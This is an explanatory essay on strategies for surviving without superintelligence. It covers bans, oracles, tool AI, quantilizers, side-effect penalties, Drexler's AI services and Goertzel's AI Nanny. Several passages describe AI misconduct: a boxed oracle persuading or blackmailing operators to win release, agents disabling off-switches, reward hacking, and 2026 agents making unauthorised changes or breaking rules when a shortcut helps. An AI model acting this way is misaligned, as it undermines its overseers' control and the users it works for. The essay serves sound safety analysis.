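# Surviving without superintelligence: proposed routes, what they can guarantee, and where they would work again

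## What survival without superintelligence would mean, and where the idea began

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is much more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Some people want to build it, carefully, partly because they expect it to help against pandemics, war and the other dangers that come with advanced technology. Others think civilisation can survive those dangers without superintelligence and should not risk building it. Since 2000, people have proposed many ways to survive without it: deliberately limited AI, limited AI that stops others from building dangerous AI, defensive technology, enhanced humans, systems with mathematically provable bounds, international bans, and ceilings on how capable an AI may be. These proposals differ in their aims, and some of the disagreement about them comes from people using the same few words differently.

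The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because it can do little else. Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build a superintelligence, as Burden (2023) explains in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival. Worry about such machines predates the term. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at all such activities could design a better machine than humans can, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, people would no longer control the pace of AI development once machines reached superintelligence, which is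 a reason to set a limit on AI capabilities somewhere below that level.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a comfortable world that never develops any further may be an existential catastrophe, while a terrible war from which civilisation recovers is not. Bostrom lists permanent technological arrest among the catastrophes, along with a world government that uses surveillance to stop progress for good. A permanent ban on superintelligence could therefore be an existential catastrophe itself, if most of humanity's potential depends on superintelligence. Whether it does is disputed, and the definition does not settle the question.

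*AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, defines survival differently. Humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. It still survives if it stagnates but runs its own life, or if it lives under the political control of AI but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Survival in this sense is therefore a weaker condition than avoiding existential catastrophe, so guaranteeing survival does not rule out such a catastrophe.

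### Delay, renunciation and substitution

People who argue against building superintelligence may want any of three things. Some want to delay it so that safety research and governments have time to catch up. Others want nobody ever to build it. A ten-year moratorium that ends on schedule can be a complete success for the first group, but for the second it fails when it expires. A third group wants weaker AI to do jobs they might otherwise have left to superintelligence, such as finding drugs or watching for new pathogens.

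These aims are easy to confuse because one policy can serve them all for a while. A legal limit on the computing power used to train an AI delays superintelligence, may be a step towards never building it, and leaves weaker systems in use. Over time, however, the aims require different things. People who want delay have to say what would justify ending it. Renunciation needs enforcement that outlasts every government that signed up. Substitution works only if weaker AI is good enough for the work, which no law can ensure. People also combine the aims, as in the treaty proposals of 2023 to 2025 that would prohibit superintelligence and keep weaker AI.

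It helps to put the same questions to every proposal. One concerns its scope, meaning the set of dangers it reduces. A smoke alarm warns a family of fire and does nothing about burglars, which is no fault in it so long as the family also locks the door. A ban on superintelligence may likewise do nothing about an engineered virus. (Bostrom's 2002 paper uses "scope" in another sense, for the number of people at risk.)

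It also matters what a proposal guarantees and on what assumptions. The plate in a lift may give a maximum load of eight people, but that figure holds only if somebody has maintained the cables. Similarly, a guarantee that an AI cannot escape from its computer is not worth much until one knows what its designers assumed about the computer and the people who run it.

The last question is replicability, or whether an approach that worked in one setting would work with another actor or technology, or in another country or period. Rules that restrain one company in one country may fail when a foreign rival catches up, even if the company follows them exactly.

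### Four survival stories and their arithmetic

Cappelen and colleagues begin with a two-step argument for doom. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the steps fails, and the paper describes four ways in which that could happen:

- **Technical plateau.** The science turns out to be too hard, and nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
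- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to such AI.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight.** Extremely powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

Only the two plateaus avoid extremely powerful AI. Nobody can choose how hard the science is, so any plan to avoid such AI has to aim for some kind of cultural plateau.

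Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" for any AI capable of threatening human survival, which need not be superintelligent. They point out that millions of roughly human-level systems might pose such a threat if they controlled weapons and much of the economy. A ban on superintelligence that allowed any number of human-level systems might therefore not produce a plateau in their sense.

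They find a problem with each story. They argue against a technical plateau by citing the steady gains from using more computing power for AI, and the prospect that AI will speed up its own improvement. Some researchers reply that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that the supply of human text will run out. These researchers may be right, but their objections are reasons to expect slow progress for a few decades, and the paper covers the next few thousand years.

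The first difficulty for the cultural plateau is deciding what to ban. The mildest proposed ban allows current systems but forbids anything much stronger, such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. This leaves weaker AI available as a substitute, but the line between allowed and forbidden systems is unclear. A harsher ban would end all machine learning, on the view that optimisation algorithms are themselves the danger. The harshest would outlaw artificial computation, including programming languages. Any of these bans would have to overcome disagreement about whether the danger is real, the money that governments and companies hope to make, and a race in which the winner gets the reward while everyone bears the risk.

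People might still come to support a ban through reasoning, as they did with the abolition of slavery, or because future AI systems persuade them. The paper looks most closely at a third route, accidents. Small accidents are likely but change few minds, while very large ones would change minds but are less likely to happen or to leave anyone able to learn from them. The philosophers worry that preventing an accident could also prevent a ban. For example, a safety device might stop an AI from destroying a city in 2030 without alarming anyone, and a stronger system might then get past the device in 2040 and destroy humanity. The philosophers do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any one accident may hardly alter the chance of a ban and certainly spares its victims. But they do want more work on turning the accidents that occur into support for a ban.

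An aligned AI need not be good, only uninterested in destroying humanity. But developers would not settle for an indifferent AI. If a very intelligent one flew off into space, they would build another that was more useful to them. A useful AI competes with people for resources and has reasons to resist their control.

The risk that oversight will fail accumulates over time, because human monitors make mistakes and shutdown switches fail. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues say a ban has the advantage of avoiding this problem, because the dangerous systems never come into existence. That seems to overstate the advantage, since somebody has to catch violators every year, and where a single missed violation is enough for disaster, the risk accumulates in the same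 way.

The four stories work as layers, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places: AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. The probability of that is a product. Take the chance that the technical barrier fails, multiply by the chance that a ban fails given that there was no barrier, then by the chance that alignment fails given both failures, then by the chance that oversight fails given all three. Someone who thinks each layer fails with probability 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. At 0.5 each the answer is about 0.06. The paper works the sum for several imaginary people:

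| | Technical barrier succeeds | Ban succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in bans | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |

Each success rate in the table assumes that the layers to its left have failed. Even the person in the last row, who has the most faith in bans relative to the other stories, gives the two plateaus together only a 33.5 per cent chance (one minus 0.95 × 0.7), and so thinks extremely powerful AI will probably arrive. The moderate optimist gives the two plateaus a 75 per cent chance.

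Multiplication also magnifies disagreement. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for any one layer differ only ninefold. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. If the chance of a plateau is 80 per cent, extremely powerful AI still arrives in one case out of five. To hold the overall risk of destruction below 5 per cent, alignment and oversight must together succeed in at least three quarters of those cases.

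The inputs are guesses, and they are hard to estimate because of the condition "given that the earlier ones failed". A world that had tried and failed to agree on a ban would probably be full of hurried, distrustful competitors, which would make its oversight worse. Equal figures in every column hide that effect. The table also omits pandemics and nuclear war. Cappelen and colleagues leave other causes of destruction for the reader to add, and mention that sophisticated AI might lower those risks while raising another. That possibility is the strongest reason for wanting superintelligence, and it was already part of the argument in 2002.

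### Relinquishment

In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* magazine that called on humanity to give up genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and robotics. Robotics, for Joy, included robots more intelligent than people, which he thought might exist by 2030. He worried most that all three technologies could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had come out of government laboratories and needed rare materials, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them.

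Joy considered and rejected other ways out. Emigrating into space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow the emigrants. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought that a shield that strong could attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, Joy's term for not developing the technologies that are too dangerous and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder with commercial technologies, and that companies would have to give up some of their secrets and everyone some privacy.

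The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alarm Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to how much Joy wanted to give up. He argued that renouncing all technology, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski had demanded, was neither possible nor desirable. Renouncing a whole field such as nanotechnology would not work either, because the field consisted of many separate efforts to make things smaller, with no single project to close down, and the same research yielded both cures and weapons. A broad ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would continue it.

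Kurzweil was willing to accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant renouncing specific dangerous designs while the rest of the field carried on. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists never build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle suggested letting devices replicate only with instructions from a secure central server, so that whoever ran the server could stop them. Kurzweil noted that this safeguard is impossible in ordinary biology, because living cells carry their own instructions. The best example of narrow relinquishment therefore could not be extended from nanotechnology to biotechnology, another of the technologies that concerned Joy. None of these examples involved machine intelligence, and Kurzweil did not say which design an AI researcher ought to renounce.

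Kurzweil cited the computer virus as evidence that societies can cope. This self-copying threat had not existed a few decades before, but defences had developed in response, and he put the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill by saying that people would respond far more vigorously to something that did. But vigour may not be what matters, because programmers learned to stop viruses by suffering thousands of them and repairing the holes afterwards. A danger that could end civilisation at the first failure would leave no chance to make such repairs.

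### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom stressed this difference two years later. He argued that trial and error cannot manage a risk that would leave no survivors to learn from it. But he also thought that a watertight ban is close to impossible in a world of many independent powers if the technology has great commercial value and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. Some cheating is tolerable under a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not under a ban on self-copying machines that could consume the biosphere.

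Bostrom added that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He used "differential technological development" to mean holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective clothing and sensors ahead of new pathogens. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in place before many independent powers have the means to attack. The policy does not need to last for ever, and even partial success does some good, so it is more forgiving than relinquishment. But it depends on someone being able to tell in advance whether a technology will increase protection or danger, and Bostrom conceded that some contribute equally to both.

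Bostrom wanted to go beyond persuasion when defence lagged dangerously behind attack. An international coalition would restrict the technology until defences were ready and, as a last resort, use force against a country that refused to join.

Bostrom included superintelligence on his list of technologies to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which people could attack with nanotechnology but not defend against it. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The advocates of protective technology who took up differential development between 2023 and 2026 were therefore using a principle whose inventor had given the opposite advice about superintelligence. His advice assumed that somebody will build superintelligence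 in any case. Without that assumption, differential development gives no particular reason to hurry superintelligence, and may give a reason to leave it until last.

### Who has to cooperate

Much of the disagreement among Joy, Kurzweil and Bostrom had been about how many people could refuse to cooperate before a plan failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute had been working on advanced AI since 2000, made that question explicit in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, because one defector or a small group can wreck it. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs a single group with enough talent, determination and money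 to finish a particular task.

A single group can usually speed up a good technology. Slowing down a bad one is hard and requires most people to cooperate. Halting one altogether tends to require everyone to cooperate, which Yudkowsky regarded as impossible. A majority is enough only if defectors cannot do catastrophic damage on their own, and he thought that whether they can do so with AI is a fact of nature that no vote can change. He expected that the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence would probably determine what happened afterwards, so his plan was for one team to build a safe system before anyone else built an unsafe one.

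How much replicability matters depends on how much cooperation a strategy requires. If Yudkowsky was right about the first machine, a local strategy has to work only once, so it hardly matters whether anyone could repeat it. Replicability is most of the problem for a ban, which has to work on every company and country able to break it, and then on each newcomer for as long as the danger lasts.

The categories can change, though, because the number of possible defectors depends on what the technology requires. Bostrom had confined his doubts about bans to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. But Cappelen and colleagues observe that developers train large AI models on special chips that are scarce and extremely difficult to make, which gives governments something to monitor. While that remains so, a ban requires the cooperation of the few countries and firms that make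 such chips or can buy them in bulk. If researchers learned to train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, a ban would require everyone's cooperation.

Yudkowsky also objected to AI whose makers deliberately cap its ability at a fixed level. He argued that even a perfectly safe capped AI makes no difference to the outcome if it can neither defeat an uncapped AI nor prevent people from building one, because somebody eventually will. On this argument, the designers of a capped AI have to explain what would stop others from building an uncapped one, as well as show that their own system is harmless.

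## 2012 to 2019: AI limited by design

Yudkowsky's objection to capped AI was that somebody would eventually build an uncapped one. Most of the designs that researchers proposed between 2012 and 2019 leave the AI's capability uncapped and restrict something else, such as whether it can act, how far it departs from what people would do, or how much it may disturb its surroundings. Several would permit superintelligence if it only answered questions or took the form of many separate services. But developers can put the same restrictions on weaker AI, so what the restrictions achieve matters to anyone who hopes that weaker AI will do the work of superintelligence.

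### Oracles and tools

An oracle is an AI that answers questions and takes no other action. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts it with a "genie", which tries to grant its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. A superintelligent genie or sovereign is plainly dangerous, while an oracle looks safer. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom worked out how people might build and use one. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, their paper covers the machine's physical security, ways to measure its accuracy, the risk that it manipulates its operators, and which questions are safe to ask.

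The operators keep the oracle AI on an isolated computer, an arrangement known as boxing. They ask it questions, read its answers and decide what to do. Even if the isolation is perfect, the answers still reach people, and a skilled enough oracle might use them to persuade, bribe or blackmail its operators into giving it more control. It might also give answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release. Bostrom later raised the concern that an AI whose goal is to predict events correctly has a reason to make events more predictable.

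The danger depends on how easily people can check an answer. If an oracle gives the factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer. There is no such check for advice on how to govern a dangerous technology, the kind of help Bostrom wanted from an early superintelligence. Boxing also doesn't protect anyone from the oracle's owner, who may use its correct answers to do harm.

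Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar in a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute. His example in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. It calculates which action would score highest on some measure, then summarises that calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky expected that even very general AI could run as a tool, and would be far safer that way.

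Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classified the proposal as a kind of oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself. Jaan Tallinn, who had discussed the idea with Karnofsky in 2011, thought the first step hid too much of the difficulty, because it assumes a program that can predict the outcome of any action. *Tools want to become agents* raises another problem. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. The AI may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself.

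The owner can refuse, but the restriction then depends more on the owner's habits than on the machine. Another owner of the same program can replace "display" with "execute".

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute), designed an AI that is allowed to act but seldom does anything very unusual. She was addressing the problem that designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so an AI that searches for the highest-scoring action will tend to find loopholes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer, which might do so by increasing deaths from some other disease.

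Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, needs a score for each action and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a source that people already regard as fairly safe, such as a careful human doing the same job. The designer chooses a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until together they make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability. (If the last action would overshoot the fraction, only part of its probability counts.) It picks at random among these actions, in proportion to their base probabilities.

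For example, suppose a human planner is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100, so a plan that had one chance in 1,000 has either one chance in 100 or none. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the planner. As q approaches zero, its choice narrows to the highest-scoring plan the planner might have produced.

Write D(a) for the probability of an action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/q, so for every action

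Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that the action does and the score overlooks. This harm can be zero but not negative. The expected cost of using the quantilizer is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions, and

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × sum of D(a) × c(a).

The final sum is the expected harm of the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. The designer needs a base distribution whose expected harm is low, but nobody has to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

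The bound requires the score to err in only one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines scores that can also miss benefits. If the score can miss unlimited benefit but only limited harm, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it can miss unlimited amounts of both, only imitation gives any guarantee.

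Suppose that a trusted person's actions each carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. With q = 0.01 the bound is 100 times that, or one in 10,000. The quantilizer reaches this limit if every catastrophic action happens to score in the top 1 per cent. One in 10,000 may be acceptable for a single decision, but an AI that does useful work makes many:

| Number of actions | Risk if the trusted person acts | Limit for the quantilizer, adding the risks | Limit if one in 10,000 holds afresh for each action |
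|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100% | 63% |

By 10,000 actions the risks add up to 100 per cent, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The last column is a little more encouraging, but it assumes that the person would remain equally safe in every situation the quantilizer's earlier choices had led to.

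The risk is much greater if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a ruinous sequence has three steps, and the trusted person takes each one time in 100, so that they complete the sequence once in a million attempts. If each step has the highest score when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always completes the sequence, because it makes each step 100 times as likely and so the whole sequence a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly over repeated decisions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extended the method to sequences of decisions and gave an efficient algorithm, but it assumed that costs are independent, and a harm built up from several steps may well violate that assumption.

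Quantilizers also have trouble with tasks that nobody knows how to do. A quantilizer never takes an action that is missing from its base distribution. If the only actions that would solve a problem have a combined chance of one in a billion under that distribution, the quantilizer can pick one of them half the time only if q is no larger than two in a billion. The bound then multiplies the base risk by at least 500 million. Even if the base risk is one in a million, the result is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound helps only when the base distribution produces a solution much more often than it produces a catastrophe. That may be true of improving a delivery schedule, but it is much less likely for the inventions people hope AI will produce to save them from some new danger.

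Someone also has to show that the base risk is one in a million. Carey's largest set of human demonstrations contained 3,835 attempts at a task. If none of that many attempts led to disaster, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the risk was below about one in 1,300. With q = 0.01, the upper limit on the quantilizer's risk of disaster would then be about 8 per cent for a single action.

Carey's experiments used three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a car is meant to reach a finishing line but scores for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot is meant to travel forwards but scores for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, the player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those agents by the intended measure. But the quantilizers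 clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory gave them a guarantee.

Developers of language models often use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-N sampling. A model produces N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. An answer must appear in at least one of the N draws to be picked, so its chance of being picked is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draw. This is the quantilizer's bound with N in place of 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises as N grows and then falls, because the picked answers increasingly owe their high scores to errors in the scoring.

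The closest recent method to a quantilizer spreads its choice over several high-scoring candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test of this method on robot-control models, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The unsteered model completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Some settings of the method raised that by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice very widely lost most of the gain. This is evidence that moderate selection can be useful, but the failures were common, and a test like this would not detect a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance.

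Taylor's broader idea of staying close to a trusted source is now standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models earn high scores without doing what their designers wanted, describes limiting a model's drift from a reference distribution as a central defence. But a limit on average drift does not by itself cap how much more likely any one action becomes, so Taylor's bound does not automatically carry over.

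### Penalties for side effects

A quantilizer limits how unusual an AI's choices can be. Other researchers tried to limit the consequences of those choices by reducing the AI's reward whenever it changed its environment too much. According to *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 to minimise change to chosen features of the environment. This penalty can't work well unless the features are well chosen.

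Turner and his co-authors wanted a penalty that needs no list of what counts as a side effect. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent its main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after taking that action, and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences. Dividing it by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing puts it on a common scale:

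adjusted reward = reward − λ × (penalty ÷ total ability after doing nothing).

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Taking a short cut would smash a vase and leave the agent able to score 10 and 4. The penalty is 6 and the total ability is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the short cut reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2. The agent will therefore take a slightly longer route to avoid the vase. This works without giving the agent any specific concern for vases, because broken things tend to get in the way of many different goals, probably including whatever its designers really wanted.

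The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on would improve its prospects on nearly every goal. The penalty also compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If it instead compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to cancel the penalty.

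Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent could reach its goal but might permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its off-switch along the way. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent careful. But the simplest version failed the off-switch test. The agent would be shut down after two steps, so if it did nothing on the first, it could still disable the switch on the second. Doing nothing therefore looked almost as good for its future as disabling the switch at once, and the penalty for disabling it was only 1. Comparing that action with being shut down would have made the penalty 250. The researchers fixed this by having the agent predict several steps ahead, so the protection depends on how good its predictions are.

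The method does not limit the probability of a catastrophe. The designer has to pick λ, and in these tests any value above 1 made the agent so cautious that it never finished its task. The agent also receives no penalty for a harm that leaves its prospects on every auxiliary goal unchanged. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used a penalty inspired by Turner's on a Claude model playing a text adventure, and the model's rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent at a similar reward. Their system raises λ after a violation and lowers it after safe actions, so they describe it as poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which is the same weakness Bostrom saw in trial and error.

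Modern agents do have side effects to limit. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models released by early 2026, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models achieved what the user wanted in 89.2 per cent of runs, but they made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent, sometimes while also completing the task. An agent asked to move one meeting might send new invitations to outside partners. Many of the unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests, where the models often guessed although they had been instructed to ask. Without those tasks, the rate was 8.4 per cent. Over all the tasks, the individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. Most of these changes would be a nuisance at worst, but the models did not reliably keep to the task on their own.

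Some practical limits are much simpler than Turner's formula. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory, and mentions other systems that block actions that are hard to reverse or give each action the least access it needs. Companies can easily copy such rules from one another, but the rules apply only to the software they control and offer little protection against an agent that can get the same result another way.

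### Many services and no single agent

Eric Drexler, whose proposed shield of tiny machines had worried Joy, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that writers on superintelligence usually made the mistake of imagining one machine with a mind, goals of its own and the ability to rewrite itself. He instead described *comprehensive AI services*, a large and growing collection of systems that each do a particular job, such as translating a document, designing an engine or testing another system.

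In Drexler's scheme, AI improves through research and development, as other technologies do. When somebody asks for a new service, developers define the task, choose the training data, build and test a system, release it, and use customer reports to make the next version. AI gradually automates each step, including research into better AI, so progress could become very fast. But the systems that carry out development are separate from the products, and neither needs to modify itself. People can control each system's inputs, memory, size and training, and can have competing systems check one another's work.

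Such a collection could eventually do everything a superintelligence could. Drexler's proposal therefore limits how people organise AI but not its total ability.

Drexler gave two main reasons why people would not need a self-directed agent. An intelligence explosion does not require one, because automated research can improve AI without it. And buyers want particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, so neither commerce nor war creates much demand for a machine with open-ended goals. He also denied that stronger optimisation makes a system more likely to develop ambitions. He argued that pressure to do a bounded task efficiently removes whatever the task does not need, so a well-optimised component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This last argument works best for narrow tasks and less well for a broad service such as running a company, which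 requires knowing a great deal about power.

Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A set of services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it. Services could also help people who want to do harm. He hoped that by then a world with very capable services would be better able to cope, which is reasonable but not guaranteed.

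### Whether agents beat tools

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, since revised, Gwern Branwen argued that competition would push people from tools to agents even if tools were safer. One reason is that human checks slow decisions. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision in high-speed trading, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed unless the human is removed. Human checks may also stop being useful. In chess matches between human-computer teams, people at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost games. Customers also want results more than advice, just as someone who asks for directions would usually prefer to be driven.

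Branwen also argued that agents learn better. A program that can choose which examples to study, run experiments or practise against itself will learn more than one that only receives data. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and then became better than any human by playing against itself. Branwen added that an agent need never perform worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and so behave as one.

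That last argument compares only performance, and an agent that can choose not to act does not offer the same protection as a tool that cannot act. Branwen's learning argument also uses a very broad idea of agency, since he counts a network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action. A system could make many such internal choices without pursuing any goal in the world. Drexler would treat most of them as part of developing or operating an ordinary service.

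The agents on sale by 2026 confirm Branwen's economic prediction. AI companies deliberately made their models more agentic because users wanted that and it made business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues that superintelligence would be lethal. The change was also as easy as critics of tool AI had feared. The first popular chatbots only produced text, and they were tools because of how people used them. When people wanted agents, developers made them largely by adding software that carries out a language model's written commands and by training the models to complete longer tasks.

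The evidence on learning is less one-sided. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had written, which is about as tool-like as training can be. This counts against Branwen's claim that tools learn poorly. But he also noted that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after only this passive training, so we can't assume a system is harmless because it only learned to predict.

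Drexler was right about some things that Branwen's essay leaves out. The agents of 2026 are products that companies train, test and replace, and most work on tasks that customers set. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler maintained that his model of how people develop and organise AI fitted events quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently than he had expected. He had pictured many separate systems, each specialised in a task, but companies instead sell one general model for translation, programming, office work and much else. If one copy of a model checks another copy's work, the two are likely to share blind spots, which weakens the independent safety checks that Drexler counted on.

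These general agents have also shown little sign of the self-directed ambition that he thought unnecessary. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of whether agents break rules when that would help them reach a goal, found that they rarely did, and found no direct evidence that they planned coherently against users. But they broke rules more often when the forbidden shortcut was more useful, or when the task was impossible without it. Raising the stakes of the task had less effect. Paying for agents to finish harder tasks may therefore create the conditions in which they break rules.

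Branwen acknowledged that law or fear of disaster might slow or stop the move to agents. Anthony Aguirre later argued for policies that favour tools, and Yoshua Bengio for a predictor with no goals. Neither a policy in one country nor a safe design in one laboratory prevents somebody elsewhere from building an agent, so others wanted to use a limited AI to stop anyone who tried.

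## 2012 to 2022: Limited AI used to stop dangerous AI

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, the risk researchers Turchin and Denkenberger call designs such as oracles and quantilizers local solutions, because each makes only one AI safe. A global solution would ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Researchers have proposed far fewer global solutions, and one of the boldest is to have a single AI hold back all the others.

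### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, who ran two AI companies, hoped for a Singularity, a time when machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. But he thought nobody yet knew how to make one go well, and that technology was letting smaller and less skilled groups do more and more damage. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested building a "mildly superhuman" AI to protect people from themselves and their technology while they solved the harder problem of making a Singularity go well. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allowed for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

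The nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a vast number of robots, as well as factories, cars and buildings. Its programmers would give it these instructions:

- Do not alter your goals or quickly increase your own intelligence.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of necessities such as food and housing.
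- Prevent any technology that would threaten your ability to carry out your other goals.
- Avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- Listen to thoughtful people who think you have misunderstood your goals.

Few proposals have as wide a scope as the nanny, which would deal with engineered viruses, hostile AI and even ordinary illness. But it may not count as limited. Goertzel put its intelligence only somewhat above the human level, yet he compared the gap to the one between humans and apes. People outdo apes in practically every intellectual field, so by the usual definition the nanny would be a superintelligence. He could not easily have made it weaker, because it has to notice anyone building a more intelligent AI. When critics asked how it would do that, he told them to imagine a very intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps.

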